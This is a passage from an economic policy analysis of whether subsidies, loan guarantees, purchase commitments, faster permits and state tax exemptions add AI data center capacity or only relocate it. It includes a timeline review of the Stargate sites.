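On Carnegie's figures, government help should almost never decide whether a large technology company builds at all. Removing the state tax incentives, doubling the electricity price and delaying the site by a year and a half would together cost less than $1.7 billion, and the project would still be worth more than $8 billion.

Location is much easier to change, because the developer is comparing sites that are all profitable. The United Arab Emirates ranks first in the model, but it leads the United States by only 3.5%, or about $350 million, which is close to the value of the American state tax incentives. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth, and a nine-month speedup would put it first. The Carnegie paper recommends relocation, with the stated aim of shifting relative progress towards democracies rather than accelerating the buildout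 overall.

An incentive can affect where projects are built much more than whether they are built, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a state offers $338 million to every 100 MW project, and that without help the projects' values are spread evenly from a loss of $1 billion to a gain of $10 billion. The offer makes profitable only those that would have lost less than $338 million, so about 3% of the projects that go ahead exist because of it. Now suppose that every project is profitable without help, and that the state's position against its best rival is spread evenly from $1 billion behind to $1 billion ahead. The same offer wins 25% of the state's projects from elsewhere. That is the but-for share for the state, and the share for the country is zero if the rivals are other states.

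A project's estimated value is only a rough guide to whether a developer will build it. Developers have limited chips, staff and management time, so they may turn down a project worth $2 billion because another is worth $3 billion. They may also build at a loss to keep up with a competitor. To predict decisions from value, an analyst needs to know how many projects are close to the point where the developer's decision would change, and companies do not publish that. Researchers have used regressions on state tax relief to try to measure developers' response directly.

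Some forecasts skip this step. *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, calculates that a 25% chip tariff would raise construction costs by 15.6% and concludes that companies would relocate, cancel or delay about 20% of planned American data centers. Only the cancellations would permanently reduce the world's compute. If all of the roughly $7 billion of costs in Carnegie's example rose by 15.6%, the site's value would fall by $1.1 billion, to nearly $9 billion. The company might move the site abroad, but it would have no financial reason to cancel it.

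### What a loan guarantee is worth

The developer in the Carnegie paper pays cash, so it has no loan for a government to guarantee. But Morgan Stanley, which the paper cites, expects the largest technology companies' cash flow to cover only about half of data center spending through 2029. A guarantee could matter for some of the projects in the other half.

Suppose a developer borrows $1.25 billion over 15 years for the building and power plant of a 100 MW site. About $1.06 billion is for the building, in line with the average debt per megawatt at the five sites that Epoch AI examined for Anthropic, and the rest is a rough allowance for gas turbines. Lenders at one of those sites, Lake Mariner in New York State, charge 7.75%. At that rate, the developer would pay $144 million a year, but a government guarantee that cut the rate to 5.75% would reduce this to $127 million. Over 15 years, the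 saving of $17 million a year is worth about $150 million today. This estimate is generous because Google already guarantees some of the rent at Lake Mariner.

In Carnegie's terms, $150 million is 1.5% of the site's value, or about the same as the gain from opening two and a half months sooner. The guarantee has such a small effect because it doesn't cover the chips. At the price of Anthropic's chip deal, chips for the same site would require up to $3.45 billion of debt. The same rate cut on a five-year chip loan would be worth another $180 million, and the owner would need a new loan each time it replaced the chips.

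A guarantee has a much larger effect when the alternative is no loan at all. Nishball and colleagues report that lenders will not fund a "neocloud", a smaller company that rents out AI chips, unless a financially strong customer signs a long contract with it or provides a backstop, which is a promise to cover the payments if the customers don't. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, pays about 10% on its unsecured bonds but only 5.9% on a loan backed by a commitment from Meta, which itself pays about 5%.

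The weaker projects fail because lenders plan for the worst case. They want a project's cash after running costs to be at least 1.3 times its debt payments, even if the guarantor ends up as the only customer. If guaranteed sales would leave $130 million a year after running costs, lenders will accept debt payments of up to $100 million a year. With no guaranteed sales, there may be no level of debt payments they would accept. Higher borrowing costs alone do not explain the failures. In SemiAnalysis's model, raising the interest rate from 5.62% to 10% still leaves a neocloud with a thin pre-tax profit margin of 5.4%, down from 14.8%.

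In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed a federal backstop that would "drop the cost of the financing, but also increase the loan to value," according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Loan to value is the share of an asset's price that a lender will cover. If it rises from 70% to 80%, a developer can use $1 billion of its own money to buy $5 billion of equipment instead of $3.3 billion. Friar soon withdrew the proposal, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), so the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would have built with the backstop.

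OpenAI and others have since found private guarantors, which makes it harder to argue that nobody else would have stepped in. Nvidia will guarantee up to $105 billion for an Ohio campus that is to supply OpenAI with about 4.25 GW, though its liability starts only as each building is finished. It has also lined up six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for its customers' projects, and may cover part of the risk on some of them, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026).

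Private guarantors could run out of capacity, though. Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect AI debt to exceed $7 trillion by 2029, more than the large technology companies can guarantee. SemiAnalysis advises lenders on these loans, so it benefits if the market grows. Still, its argument shows that a public guarantee would be most likely to add compute at small firms without a rich supplier or customer to back their loans. Even there, a chip shortage would limit any increase in total compute worldwide.

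### What a purchase commitment is worth

A government can also promise to buy some of a site's computing capacity. If it bought 20% of the capacity of Carnegie's site at 25% above the market price, revenue would rise by 5% and the site's value by about $850 million, over five times the value of the loan guarantee. If it paid the market price and the site would have sold out anyway, the purchase would add nothing to the site's value, because the government would only be replacing another customer.

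A promise to buy computing may still get the site built, because it gives lenders the minimum revenue they want. In Nvidia's backstops for neoclouds, Nvidia agrees to buy computing for six years at set prices, which average $2.36 an hour in SemiAnalysis's illustration. At those prices the neocloud roughly breaks even or loses a little, but it can repay its debt. It hopes to rent to others for more and shares the excess with Nvidia. In the first year, it might charge $6.75 an hour when the guaranteed price is $3.68, give Nvidia 40% of the difference, and keep $5.52.

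The neocloud would be better off without the backstop if it could borrow anyway. SemiAnalysis calculates a yearly return of 25.4% with the backstop and up to 40.7% without it. If a company accepts the lower return, that is good evidence that it could not otherwise get the money on reasonable terms. Buying a public guarantee would be similar evidence if the government charged a substantial fee for it, but companies will take a free guarantee whether or not they need it.

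The European Union is trying purchase commitments on a large scale. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invites companies to build large AI data centers from which the EU's supercomputing body and member states will buy computing time. According to EuroHPC JU's answers to bidders, companies can ask for the public money upfront or as payments over five years. Upfront money reduces what a developer has to raise, while later payments help only if the developer can borrow against them.

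According to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026), up to €10 billion of public funding is "expected to unlock" at least €20 billion of private investment. The full €20 billion would be additional only if companies would have invested none of it in Europe without the call. The call was still open in early December 2026, so there are no winning projects to check this against.

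### Making applicants document the alternative

European law requires companies seeking subsidies to make a similar comparison. EU governments generally need the European Commission's approval for large subsidies, known as State aid. The Commission's *Guidelines on State aid for climate environmental protection and energy 2022* (2022) set separate tests for whether the aid changes what the company does, called the incentive effect, and whether the amount is no more than necessary. To pass, the applicant has to describe what it would do without the aid.

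The amount of aid usually depends on the funding gap. If a project's value $V$ is negative at a normal rate of return, the gap is the sum that would raise it to zero. If the company would otherwise build something else, the gap is the difference in value between the two projects. The European Commission (2021) caps aid for Important Projects of Common European Interest at this gap. At Carnegie's prices, a 100 MW site with a value of $10 billion has no funding gap and would qualify for no aid.

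The aid in a guarantee is the interest rate the company would have paid alone, minus the rate it pays with the guarantee and any fee. The $150 million figure above comes from this calculation. The Commission may count the whole loan as aid only in exceptional cases, when a company in difficulty could not repay the loan itself. Lexxion's *Applying the Funding Gap Method to an Important Project*, a legal analysis by Phedon Nicolaides, explains both rules through a 2024 court case about Danish support for a road and rail link to Germany.

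The case also shows how much latitude the applicant has. A ferry company complained that the Commission had accepted low revenue forecasts, which made the gap look larger. The forecasts assumed that tolls would match 2007 ferry prices, adjusted for inflation, even though the new crossing would be faster. Nicolaides found this unconvincing, but the court accepted it because a challenger must show that the Commission's assessment is implausible, not just that another was reasonable. The court also allowed Denmark to adjust the guarantee's size, fee and duration until the aid matched the gap.

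The weakness of a funding gap calculation is that the applicant writes the counterfactual. The European Commission's *Guidance on Funding Gap Calculation and Reporting* has companies fill in a template with their own costs, revenues and sources of finance. A data center developer would have to forecast rental prices years ahead, and officials would struggle to dispute small differences in the forecast. Near break-even, lowering the starting price in Carnegie's example by 30 cents an hour would create a funding gap of about $500 million. Officials can compare the forecast with board papers and investor presentations, but a company that expects to apply can write these documents with the application in mind.

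Dates are harder to adjust. Under EU rules, aid granted after work has started has no incentive effect, whatever the company says about its plans, although aid to expand the same project can still qualify. The rule excludes only the clearest cases, because a company can apply early for a project it has already decided to build. It would still have ruled out aid for the original buildings at Abilene if OpenAI and its partners had first applied at the White House announcement, when construction was already under way.

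## Statistical estimates from state tax exemptions

Most American states waive sales tax on the servers and other equipment that large data centers buy. States adopted these exemptions at different times, so researchers can compare data center growth in states that had one with growth in states that did not. These comparisons are the most direct quantitative evidence of the effect of any form of facilitation, but estimates of the share of growth that would not have happened without the exemptions range from 24% to 90%.

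### Business incentives in general

Bartik's *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018) reviewed 34 estimates from 30 American studies of tax breaks and grants to individual firms. Bartik concluded that a typical incentive changes the decision of 2% to 25% of the firms that receive it, and that the rest would have made a similar decision anyway.

Many of these studies probably overestimate the effect. This can happen when officials mainly help firms that were already about to expand and the researcher compares them with firms that were not. *How effective are local economic development incentives?*, a summary from Bartik's employer, the Upjohn Institute, gives a median but-for share of 23.5% for the studies that probably err upward, zero for those that probably err downward, and 3.4% for those with no obvious bias. The median of all 34 was 12.7%, but the true figure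 for a typical incentive is probably lower because most of the estimates err upward.

Data center exemptions could change more decisions than typical incentives do. Data centers spend far more on taxable equipment than most businesses do, and they replace it every three to five years, so a sales tax exemption can be worth much more to them than an ordinary incentive is to a factory.

### Where the 90% figure came from

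The highest estimate comes from *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), an evaluation by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission. JLARC estimated that the exemption saved data centers about $400 million between the 2010 and 2017 fiscal years, equal to 21% of their estimated operating costs over 20 years. It then used a scale developed by Bartik to convert that share of costs into a but-for share of "up to 90 percent".

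A simple rule shows how the figure can get so high. Suppose that activity rises by about 10% for every 1% cut in costs. If an exemption is worth a fraction $c$ of costs, then:

$$\text{but-for share} = 1-(1-c)^{10}$$

This rule may not be Bartik's exact scale, but it gives 91% for an exemption worth 21% of costs. If activity were half as sensitive to costs, the exponent would be 5 and the share would be 69%. Under the original rule, Bartik's range of 2% to 25% corresponds to incentives worth about 0.2% to 3% of costs. JLARC applied the scale to a much larger incentive, where small errors in the assumed sensitivity change the estimated share a lot.

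The result also depends on which costs the analyst counts. On the Carnegie Endowment's figures, state tax incentives are worth roughly 5% of an AI data center's lifetime costs, including chips. Applying the same rule to that percentage gives a but-for share of about 40%.

JLARC warned that the method considers only costs, not other reasons for choosing a site, and that nobody can verify executives' motives. Those other reasons are unusually strong in Northern Virginia, which had at least two dozen internet exchange points (where networks connect to one another) and was already the world's largest data center market. A but-for share of 90% would mean that, without the exemption, companies would have built only a tenth of what they built with it. Yet JLARC used 90%, an upper limit, to calculate the exemption's effect on jobs and state GDP.

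Hardee, Hill and Shepherd (2022) then applied this estimate to Georgia in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*. They had almost no data of their own, because too few companies had claimed Georgia's exemption for the state to release their tax records. They assumed that the exemption had caused 90% of data center construction, dropping the "up to" from the earlier estimate. As support, they cited sources who worked in or for the industry that receives the exemption, and who said that an exemption might not "seal the deal" but that the lack of one could "kill the deal". They also used "but for" in the opposite sense, writing that only 10% of the activity would have occurred "but for" the incentive.

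### The Georgia and Minnesota regressions

By 2025 the same University of Georgia institute had much better data, including the property data firm Aterio's list of data centers in all 50 states. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd 2025) used this data to replace the borrowed 90% with an estimate of 30%. *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd 2025) used the same method for Minnesota and found that the share had fallen from 50% to 24%, though its summary dates the fall from 2013 to 2024 and its main text from 2011 to 2025.

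| Source | Incentive | But-for share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartik | Typical American business incentives | 2–25% | Review of 34 estimates |
| JLARC | Virginia exemption | Up to 90% | Share of costs, converted with a scale |
| Hardee and colleagues | Georgia exemption | 90% | Assumption borrowed from Virginia |
| Justice and Shepherd | Georgia exemption | 30% | Regression |
| Justice and Shepherd | Minnesota exemption | 50%, falling to 24% | Regression |

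Both 2025 estimates come from a fixed-effects regression, which compares changes over time in different states. Suppose that data center activity in one state rises from 100 to 200 after it adopts an exemption, and from 100 to 140 in similar states without one. The method assumes that the first state would also have reached 140 without the exemption. The estimated effect of the exemption is therefore the other 60, or 30% of the total.

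With many states and years, a typical regression of this kind is:

$$\ln Y_{st} = a_s + g_t + \beta E_{st} + \delta X_{st} + u_{st}$$

$Y_{st}$ is data center activity in state $s$ in year $t$, and $E_{st}$ is 1 if the state has an exemption and 0 if it does not. $a_s$ captures anything about a state that doesn't change over time, such as its earthquake risk, and $g_t$ captures anything that changes in all states at once, such as demand for AI. $X_{st}$ is a set of measured conditions that change differently in each state, for which Justice and Shepherd used electricity prices, the availability of labour, and wages in data processing. $u_{st}$ is the variation that the other terms don't account for.

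The but-for share is $1-\exp(-\beta)$. A share of 30% means a state has about 43% more activity with the exemption than without it, and a share of 50% means it has twice as much.

Activity here means estimated jobs, not computing capacity or a count of actual jobs. For Minnesota, Justice and Shepherd multiplied each data center's floor space by a number of employees per thousand square feet, which they estimated from companies' applications for the exemption. They did the same for Georgia. The regressions therefore track floor space more closely than compute, and a modern AI hall can hold far more computing power than an older hall of the same size.

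If large sites respond less to tax relief than small ones, the share of sites that depend on an exemption will be higher than the share of megawatts that do. A hypothetical state has eight 20 MW data centers, each with a 35% chance of depending on the exemption, and two 500 MW campuses, each with a 5% chance. On average, 29% of the sites but only 9% of the megawatts would depend on the exemption.

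### What could bias the regressions

States don't adopt exemptions at random. Virginia's legislature wrote its first exemption in 2008 to attract a particular data center. If a state adopts an exemption because a project is already likely, the regression estimate of the exemption's effect includes growth that would have happened without it.

*Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) has a similar problem in estimating how data centers affect jobs. A fixed-effects regression suggested that a county's private employment rose by 15% after its first large data center opened. But those counties had already been growing faster than others, by 13.6% against 7.8% between 2003 and 2007. A method that accounted for this gave an estimate of only 4.2%. This suggests that Georgia's 30% is more likely to be too high than too low, but it would be wrong to cut it by the same proportion,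 because the paper measured the effect of data centers, not of tax relief.

The controls also leave out the availability of power. Electricity prices are a poor substitute, because a state can have cheap electricity and a five-year wait for a grid connection. If the states that adopted exemptions also had spare grid capacity, the estimated effect of the exemptions would include some of the effect of available power.

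States also adopted exemptions in different years, so the regression partly compares late adopters with early ones. This can distort the estimate in either direction if the effect changes over time. Justice and Shepherd concluded that the effect in Minnesota fell by half.

Bahar and Wright preferred a method called synthetic control, which compares each place with a weighted mix of places without the policy or project, chosen so that the mix had the same growth beforehand. Justice and Shepherd considered it for Minnesota but rejected it because they were concerned about internal validity (whether it would isolate the effect of the exemption) and the availability of data. The shortage of comparison states is probably part of the difficulty. Bahar and Wright could choose from about 3,000 counties without a large data center. But the National Taxpayers Union counted 38 states in July 2026 that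 either exempted data center equipment or had no general sales tax, which leaves only 12 for comparison.

Better estimates would need more detail than whether a state has an exemption. The National Taxpayers Union, which advocates lower taxes, counts only two states that give every data center an exemption by right. Bartik called for data on the size of incentives and how they change across comparable places, but Fortune (2026) reports that at least 14 states don't disclose what their data center tax breaks cost.

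Researchers could also use eligibility rules to measure the response. Since August 2025, Florida has limited its exemption to data centers with at least 100 MW of IT power. If tax relief changes what companies build, planned projects should cluster just above 100 MW, with few just below. Georgia requires an investment of $250 million in counties with more than 50,000 people but only $75 million in slightly smaller ones, so researchers could compare counties on either side of the population cutoff. That comparison would mostly show whether companies moved between counties, whereas the Florida test would at least measure the response in megawatts.

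### When every state has an exemption

Justice and Shepherd attribute Minnesota's falling share to competition from other states that adopted exemptions or relaxed their rules. The reference case determines whether competition lowers the but-for share.

Suppose four equally attractive states compete for 100 projects, and an exemption doubles a state's chance of winning relative to each rival. If only Minnesota has an exemption, it wins 40 projects instead of 25, so 37.5% of its projects depend on the exemption (the but-for share). If all four states have one, each wins 25 again, but Minnesota would win only about 14 if it alone gave up its exemption. Its but-for share is now 43%, because without the exemption it would be at a disadvantage to its rivals instead of level with them.

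If all four states repealed their exemptions together, Minnesota would keep its 25 projects and the but-for share would be zero. The decline from 50% to 24% in Justice and Shepherd looks more like a move towards this second answer. A Minnesota legislator deciding whether to repeal the exemption needs the first answer, which assumes that Minnesota repeals alone. For national compute, the relevant comparison is with every state repealing its exemption, and in this example companies build all 100 projects with or without the exemptions.

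### Large technology companies and landlords

Bahar and Wright distinguish hyperscale operators, such as Google and Meta, which build large campuses for their own computing, from colocation operators, such as Equinix, which build data centers and lease the space to tenants. State incentives were worth about 2% of construction investment in the typical hyperscale county and 62% in the typical colocation county. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a later summary of the research, concludes that power, land and fibre decide where hyperscale sites go, and that subsidies may matter more for colocation.

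The 2% and 62% come from a calculation that Bahar and Wright describe as an accounting benchmark, and they are not but-for shares. Bahar and Wright took the annual cost of data center incentives in ten states that publish it, divided each state's total among the counties in their sample, and added up ten years of payments at a 3% discount rate. They then compared the result with construction costs of $1,500 per square foot.

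The 62% is too high to take literally. A sales tax exemption is worth only a few percent of what a company buys. At Georgia's state rate of 4%, a data center and its tenants would have to buy equipment worth more than 15 times the cost of the building for the exemption to reach 62% of construction investment. The sample may partly explain the high figure, because it excludes established centers such as Northern Virginia. JLARC found that Richmond and Southside, the next-largest areas in the state, together had only a quarter of Virginia's data center investment between 2009 and 2018. If Bahar and Wright divided all of Virginia's $732 million a year among the remaining counties, they made incentives there look several times larger than they were.

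The direction of the difference is more believable than its size. Colocation operators and their tenants made 69% of the investment by companies using Virginia's exemption up to 2017. They often build near cities and existing networks, where several states may have equally good sites. A hyperscale company that needs hundreds of megawatts has fewer places to choose from. Most frontier AI capacity is in large campuses, so a but-for share estimated from all data centers, such as Georgia's 30%, probably overstates the effect on AI compute.

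The industry disputes that tax relief matters little to large operators. The Uptime Institute's *US states rethink tax breaks amid rising scrutiny and costs* (2026) calls tax incentives "a key factor" in where they build or expand. This can be reconciled with the 2%, because a small saving can decide between two sites that are otherwise almost equal.

### Cancelled projects as a comparison group

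In their updated work, Bahar and Wright compared job growth in counties where data centers opened with job growth in counties where companies had announced data centers and then cancelled them. They used about 1,500 data centers and 52 cancelled projects. This choice of comparison counties is the best idea in this research for studying compute, because a county where a company planned to build is much more likely than an average county to have the power, land and fibre that a data center needs.

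The change of comparison may have greatly reduced the estimated job gain. The earlier version of the research, which used synthetic control, estimated about 500 extra information-sector jobs in a typical county. The Brookings summary reports a gain of roughly 100 to 200 jobs. The sample and the sectors also changed, so the new comparison may not explain the whole drop.

To study compute, researchers could track developers instead of counties. Suppose developers cancel 5 GW of projects because local officials refuse permission, and within two years build 4 GW elsewhere that they had not previously planned. Permission for the original sites would then have added only 1 GW to the national total by that date, because the other 4 GW was relocated. Tracking developers would measure this relocation directly, which the state regressions can't do.

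Cancellations are useful evidence only when something unrelated to the developer's own prospects caused them. A developer that cancelled because it ran out of money or customers would probably build nothing elsewhere, and the researcher would wrongly count the whole project as compute lost for lack of permission. Even in the useful cases, the researcher would have to estimate how much the developer would have built elsewhere without the cancellation, perhaps by looking at similar companies that had lost no sites.

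There are now enough projects to try this. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026), a study of local resistance, lists 2,191 proposed developments, drawn partly from Epoch AI's data, and classifies them as continued or cancelled. A larger sample would help, because 52 cancellations allow only a rough estimate. If developers replaced half of the cancelled projects, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points in either direction, before accounting for differences in project size.

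Following the developer is difficult because Amazon and Google have used subsidiaries with unfamiliar names to plan sites, and local officials often sign non-disclosure agreements. Opening dates are also imprecise. Bahar and Wright inferred many of theirs from when volunteers first drew a building on OpenStreetMap, a public online map. They checked 11 of these dates against Texas tax records and found that 82% were within two years. That is accurate enough to study jobs over a decade, but not to detect a six-month acceleration.

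### From one state to the country

A state estimate counts a project as a gain even if it would otherwise have gone to another state. In 2009, North Carolina and Virginia were competing for an Apple data center. According to Justice and Shepherd in the Georgia evaluation, North Carolina seemed to be ahead until Apple showed more interest in Virginia. North Carolina's legislature then quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple chose North Carolina. If the tax break decided Apple's choice, the data center was additional for North Carolina but not for the United States. Virginia responded by broadening its own exemption the following year.

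Interviews support the same conclusion. Every data center representative JLARC interviewed said that Virginia's exemption was the deciding factor between sites with similar costs. A company choosing between two similar sites has usually already decided to build.

In the additionality formula, national displacement is the fraction of a state's extra projects that would otherwise have gone to other states. With Georgia's 30%, the national but-for share is 15% if that fraction is half and 3% if it is nine-tenths. Nobody seems to have measured this fraction for data centers. It is probably high for the largest technology companies, because tax relief adds little to the value of projects that are already very profitable.

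Customers in the Atlanta area took up about 706 MW of additional data center capacity in 2024, according to one of the counts that Justice and Shepherd cite. If 30% of that depended on Georgia's exemption, the exemption added about 210 MW in the state. If nine-tenths of that 210 MW would otherwise have gone to other states, the national gain was about 21 MW, and the global gain was smaller still if chips were scarce.

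Relocation can also inflate the state estimate. Suppose two states would each have 100 MW without any exemption, and an exemption moves 15 MW from the second to the first, leaving them with 85 MW and 115 MW respectively. A regression that uses the second state as its comparison would put the exemption's effect at 30 MW, twice the first state's real gain. The error is smaller if the lost projects come from many states, but it could be substantial where neighbouring states compete closely.

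Bahar and Wright did test whether data centers displace jobs from nearby counties. In the earlier version of their research, counties next to a hyperscale county did not lose jobs, and total employment across the wider commuting area rose by 1.7%. This is evidence that data centers don't take workers from neighbouring counties, but it doesn't show whether the data centers would otherwise have opened in another state.

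The 30% figure is therefore better treated as a generous estimate of how a single state's exemption affects that state than as a central estimate of its effect on the country. A federal exemption would give no state an advantage over another, so it could add to American capacity only by making unprofitable projects profitable, bringing projects forward, or attracting them from abroad.

### Faster permits and power

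The tax estimates don't transfer well to other forms of facilitation, because companies usually consider tax relief late in choosing a site. Bahar and Wright describe developers as first ruling out places without enough power, fibre, suitable land or, if the cooling requires it, water, and then comparing costs and incentives. A study of exemptions mostly measures how companies choose among sites that already meet these requirements, but a new transmission line or a faster permit can change which sites meet them.

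Help with power could therefore have a larger but-for share than tax relief, especially when sites are the binding constraint. But that share could be close to zero if companies have other suitable sites, or if chips are scarcer than sites. Bahar and Wright found that 868 counties without a large data center had at least one high-voltage substation at the start of their sample. Being near the grid is therefore not rare, although many of those substations may lack spare capacity for a large campus.

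The effect of electric power is hard to isolate by comparing places that have it with places that don't. Bahar and Wright tried to estimate data centers' effect on jobs by using older substations to predict where data centers would open as the industry grew nationally. But the substations also predicted growth in manufacturing and finance, which data centers should have affected little, so counties with strong grids were evidently growing for other reasons too. A regression of compute on grid capacity could be biased for the same reason.

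The evidence on permits is better, but it comes from solar power. In *State Capacity and Clean Energy Investment* (2026), Wright compared nearby solar projects that dealt with different offices because they were on opposite sides of a boundary between districts of the Army Corps of Engineers, a federal agency that issues permits for work affecting waterways and wetlands. Where an office's non-energy workload was one standard deviation heavier, projects waited three to five months longer for a final outcome in the queue but were no less likely to be built.

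If data centers respond the same way, faster permits mainly make them open sooner. Opening a 1 GW campus three to five months early would add about 0.25 to 0.4 GW-years of capacity and nothing after that. The comparison is limited because Wright studied differences in how busy permit offices were, not what happens when a government refuses a permit or removes the requirement. Data center developers may also be less willing to wait than solar developers, since their chips lose value quickly and their competitors are building at the same time.

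## What was already under way at the Stargate sites

A data center's own history can sometimes show whether it needed government help, which averages across states can't. The timeline test compares the dates of a project's land deal, permit filings, equipment orders, financing and first construction with the date of the government act that supposedly caused the project. For example, an announcement in January can't be the reason a developer broke ground the previous May.

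An act can still affect work that began before it, by speeding up the project or making it bigger. And a developer that starts work after an act might have started anyway. The test therefore gives an upper limit on what the act caused, and the true effect may be far lower.

The test is less reliable because developers may start early when they expect help. *The Santa Teresa Data Center*, from the local news site El Chuqueño, reports that two contractors for the Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, filed paperwork on 18 September 2025, the day before county commissioners voted for the project's tax exemptions. The contractors may have filed because they expected the vote to pass.

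To allow for this, an analyst can date a government act from when a developer could first have expected it, which may be well before officials announced it. The analyst can also consider how far the developer had already committed itself. A company loses far more money by abandoning a half-built hall than by abandoning a permit application, so a developer that has already paid for the hall either would have gone ahead without help or was nearly certain of getting it.

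### Abilene before and after the announcement

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has the best-documented history. In July 2024, its developer, Crusoe, announced the first 200 MW and plans to expand across a 1.2 GW site (Crusoe 2024). Most of the other dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a history based on satellite images and company statements, and *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, a newsletter from Cleanview, which tracks data centers and their power supply.

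| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2022 | A 200 MW grid substation already stands at the site |
| May 2024 | Land clearing begins |
| July 2024 | Crusoe announces 200 MW and the 1.2 GW plan |
| About August 2024 | Crusoe applies for a permit for a 360 MW gas plant |
| September 2024 | The first two buildings start to go up |
| December 2024 | Crusoe orders 10 gas turbines |
| **January 2025** | **White House announcement** |
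| March 2025 | Construction starts on buildings 3 and 4 |
| June 2025 | Crusoe orders 19 more turbines |
| September 2025 | Building 1 is fully running |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 are running (estimate) |
| September 2026 | Oracle confirms that it has delivered six buildings, with 618 MW of IT power |
| November 2026 | All eight buildings are running, with 824 MW of IT power (estimate) |

The White House announcement did not cause Crusoe to start building at Abilene or to plan a 1.2 GW campus. Crusoe is also unlikely to have acted in anticipation of it, because land clearing began more than five months before the November 2024 election, when nobody could have counted on an event hosted by the winner. The turbine order came after the election and might have been a response to the result, but Crusoe had applied for the gas permit that summer.

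The announcement could have affected the later buildings. Only two of the eight, with a quarter of the IT power, were under construction in January 2025. The other six were still planned, and plans of that size often shrink. But there is no sign that construction sped up. Cleanview measured 12 months from the start of vertical construction to the opening of the first pair, the fastest it has recorded. Crusoe meant to finish the next pair in March 2026, also after 12 months, and missed that date. Epoch AI estimates that they were running in late May, while Cleanview reported them still offline in June. White House support may have prevented a longer delay, but the dates provide no evidence that it did.

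The delay also means that Stargate had less capacity running in April 2026 than was estimated at the time. Epoch AI's survey that month estimated that four buildings were running at Abilene, with a capacity of 0.6 GW of facility power. Its later history of the site shows only two running by then, with a quarter of the campus's eventual IT power, which implies about 0.3 GW. Announced capacity across the programme was therefore about thirty times running capacity, rather than the fifteen times implied by the survey.

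### The six-day permit

Abilene did get help from Texas and from local officials before January 2025. According to Cleanview's newsletter, the state approved the gas plant's permit six days after Crusoe applied. *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*, an investigation by the climate news organisation Floodlight, explains that such speed was possible because Crusoe obtained minor air permits, which don't require environmental reviews or public comment. A large new source of pollution normally needs a major permit, which involves both.

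The dates conflict slightly. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, a project page from the same firm as the newsletter, puts the application in January 2025. Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus* reported filings that month for the plant, which would cost up to $500 million. But Floodlight found that the developers secured the minor permits in 2024, which supports the earlier date. There may have been more than one filing. The six-day figure comes only from the newsletter.

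The permit came after land clearing, so it did not cause the campus to start, but it may have made some power available earlier. The first two buildings probably didn't need the gas plant, because Epoch AI judged that the older substation, expanded in 2024, could supply both, and Crusoe finished the plant only in January 2026. The plant is more likely to have sped up Buildings 3 and 4, which Epoch AI estimates were running by late May. The site's larger substation looked complete in a satellite image from late July. If the two buildings would otherwise have waited for that substation until then, the gas plant made 206 MW of IT power available about two months earlier, which is a little under 0.04 GW-years.

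That figure could easily be too high or too low. The substation already looked nearly complete in January and may have been working by May, in which case the gas plant added nothing. Crusoe told Floodlight that the turbines are only for backup, although thermal images showed at least one running in late March. If the grid connection took longer than the satellite images suggest, the plant could have added more.

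Local officials may also have granted tax relief early on. In the July 2024 announcement, Crusoe thanked the city for its support. Urban Renewal Atlas' *Taylor County* describes a ten-year waiver of 85% of property taxes, but it is a weak source that wrongly dates the Stargate announcement to 2024. Even if the waiver is real, we can't tell how it affected Crusoe's decision without knowing when officials voted on it.

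### The other six sites

Developers began work at the other six sites between August 2025 and January 2026. The table's facility power figures come from Epoch AI's April survey. Most of the start dates and running capacities come from Epoch AI's site histories, *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*. The month beside each running capacity shows when the latest evidence dates from. The last column leaves out the general sales tax exemptions that most states offer, and "unclear" means only that no specific act stands out.

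| Site | Work began | Planned facility power | Running IT power | Power source | Specific government help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 1.2 GW | 824 MW (Nov 2026) | Grid and on-site gas | Fast state air permits, 2024 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Aug 2025 | 2.0 GW | 0 (July 2026) | On-site gas | Unclear |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Sept–Oct 2025 | 2.2 GW | 0 (July 2026) | On-site fuel cells | State energy-rule exemption, April 2025; county tax exemptions, Sept 2025 |
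| Milam County, Texas | Sept 2025 | 1.2 GW | 0 (July 2026) | Mostly new generation and storage | Unclear |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Jan 2026 | 1.3 GW | 0 (July 2026) | Grid | Unclear |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Dec 2025 | 1.4 GW | 0 (May 2026) | Grid | Township tax abatement, July 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Late 2025 | Under 0.3 GW | 0 (April 2026) | Grid | Unclear |

Abilene is probably still the only one of the seven sites running in December 2026. The first building in Milam County was due for handover by October. If installation and commissioning take six months, as Epoch AI allows for Shackelford County, it would open in about April 2027. Epoch AI expects the first Shackelford building to start running in August 2027. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* suggests an earlier date, between late 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. The other sites have no firm opening dates before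 late 2028.

Work at all six sites started after the White House announcement, so the timeline test can't rule it out as a cause. The sites account for about 8.4 GW of the 9.6 GW planned, so the most the announcement could have caused is almost 90% of the programme.

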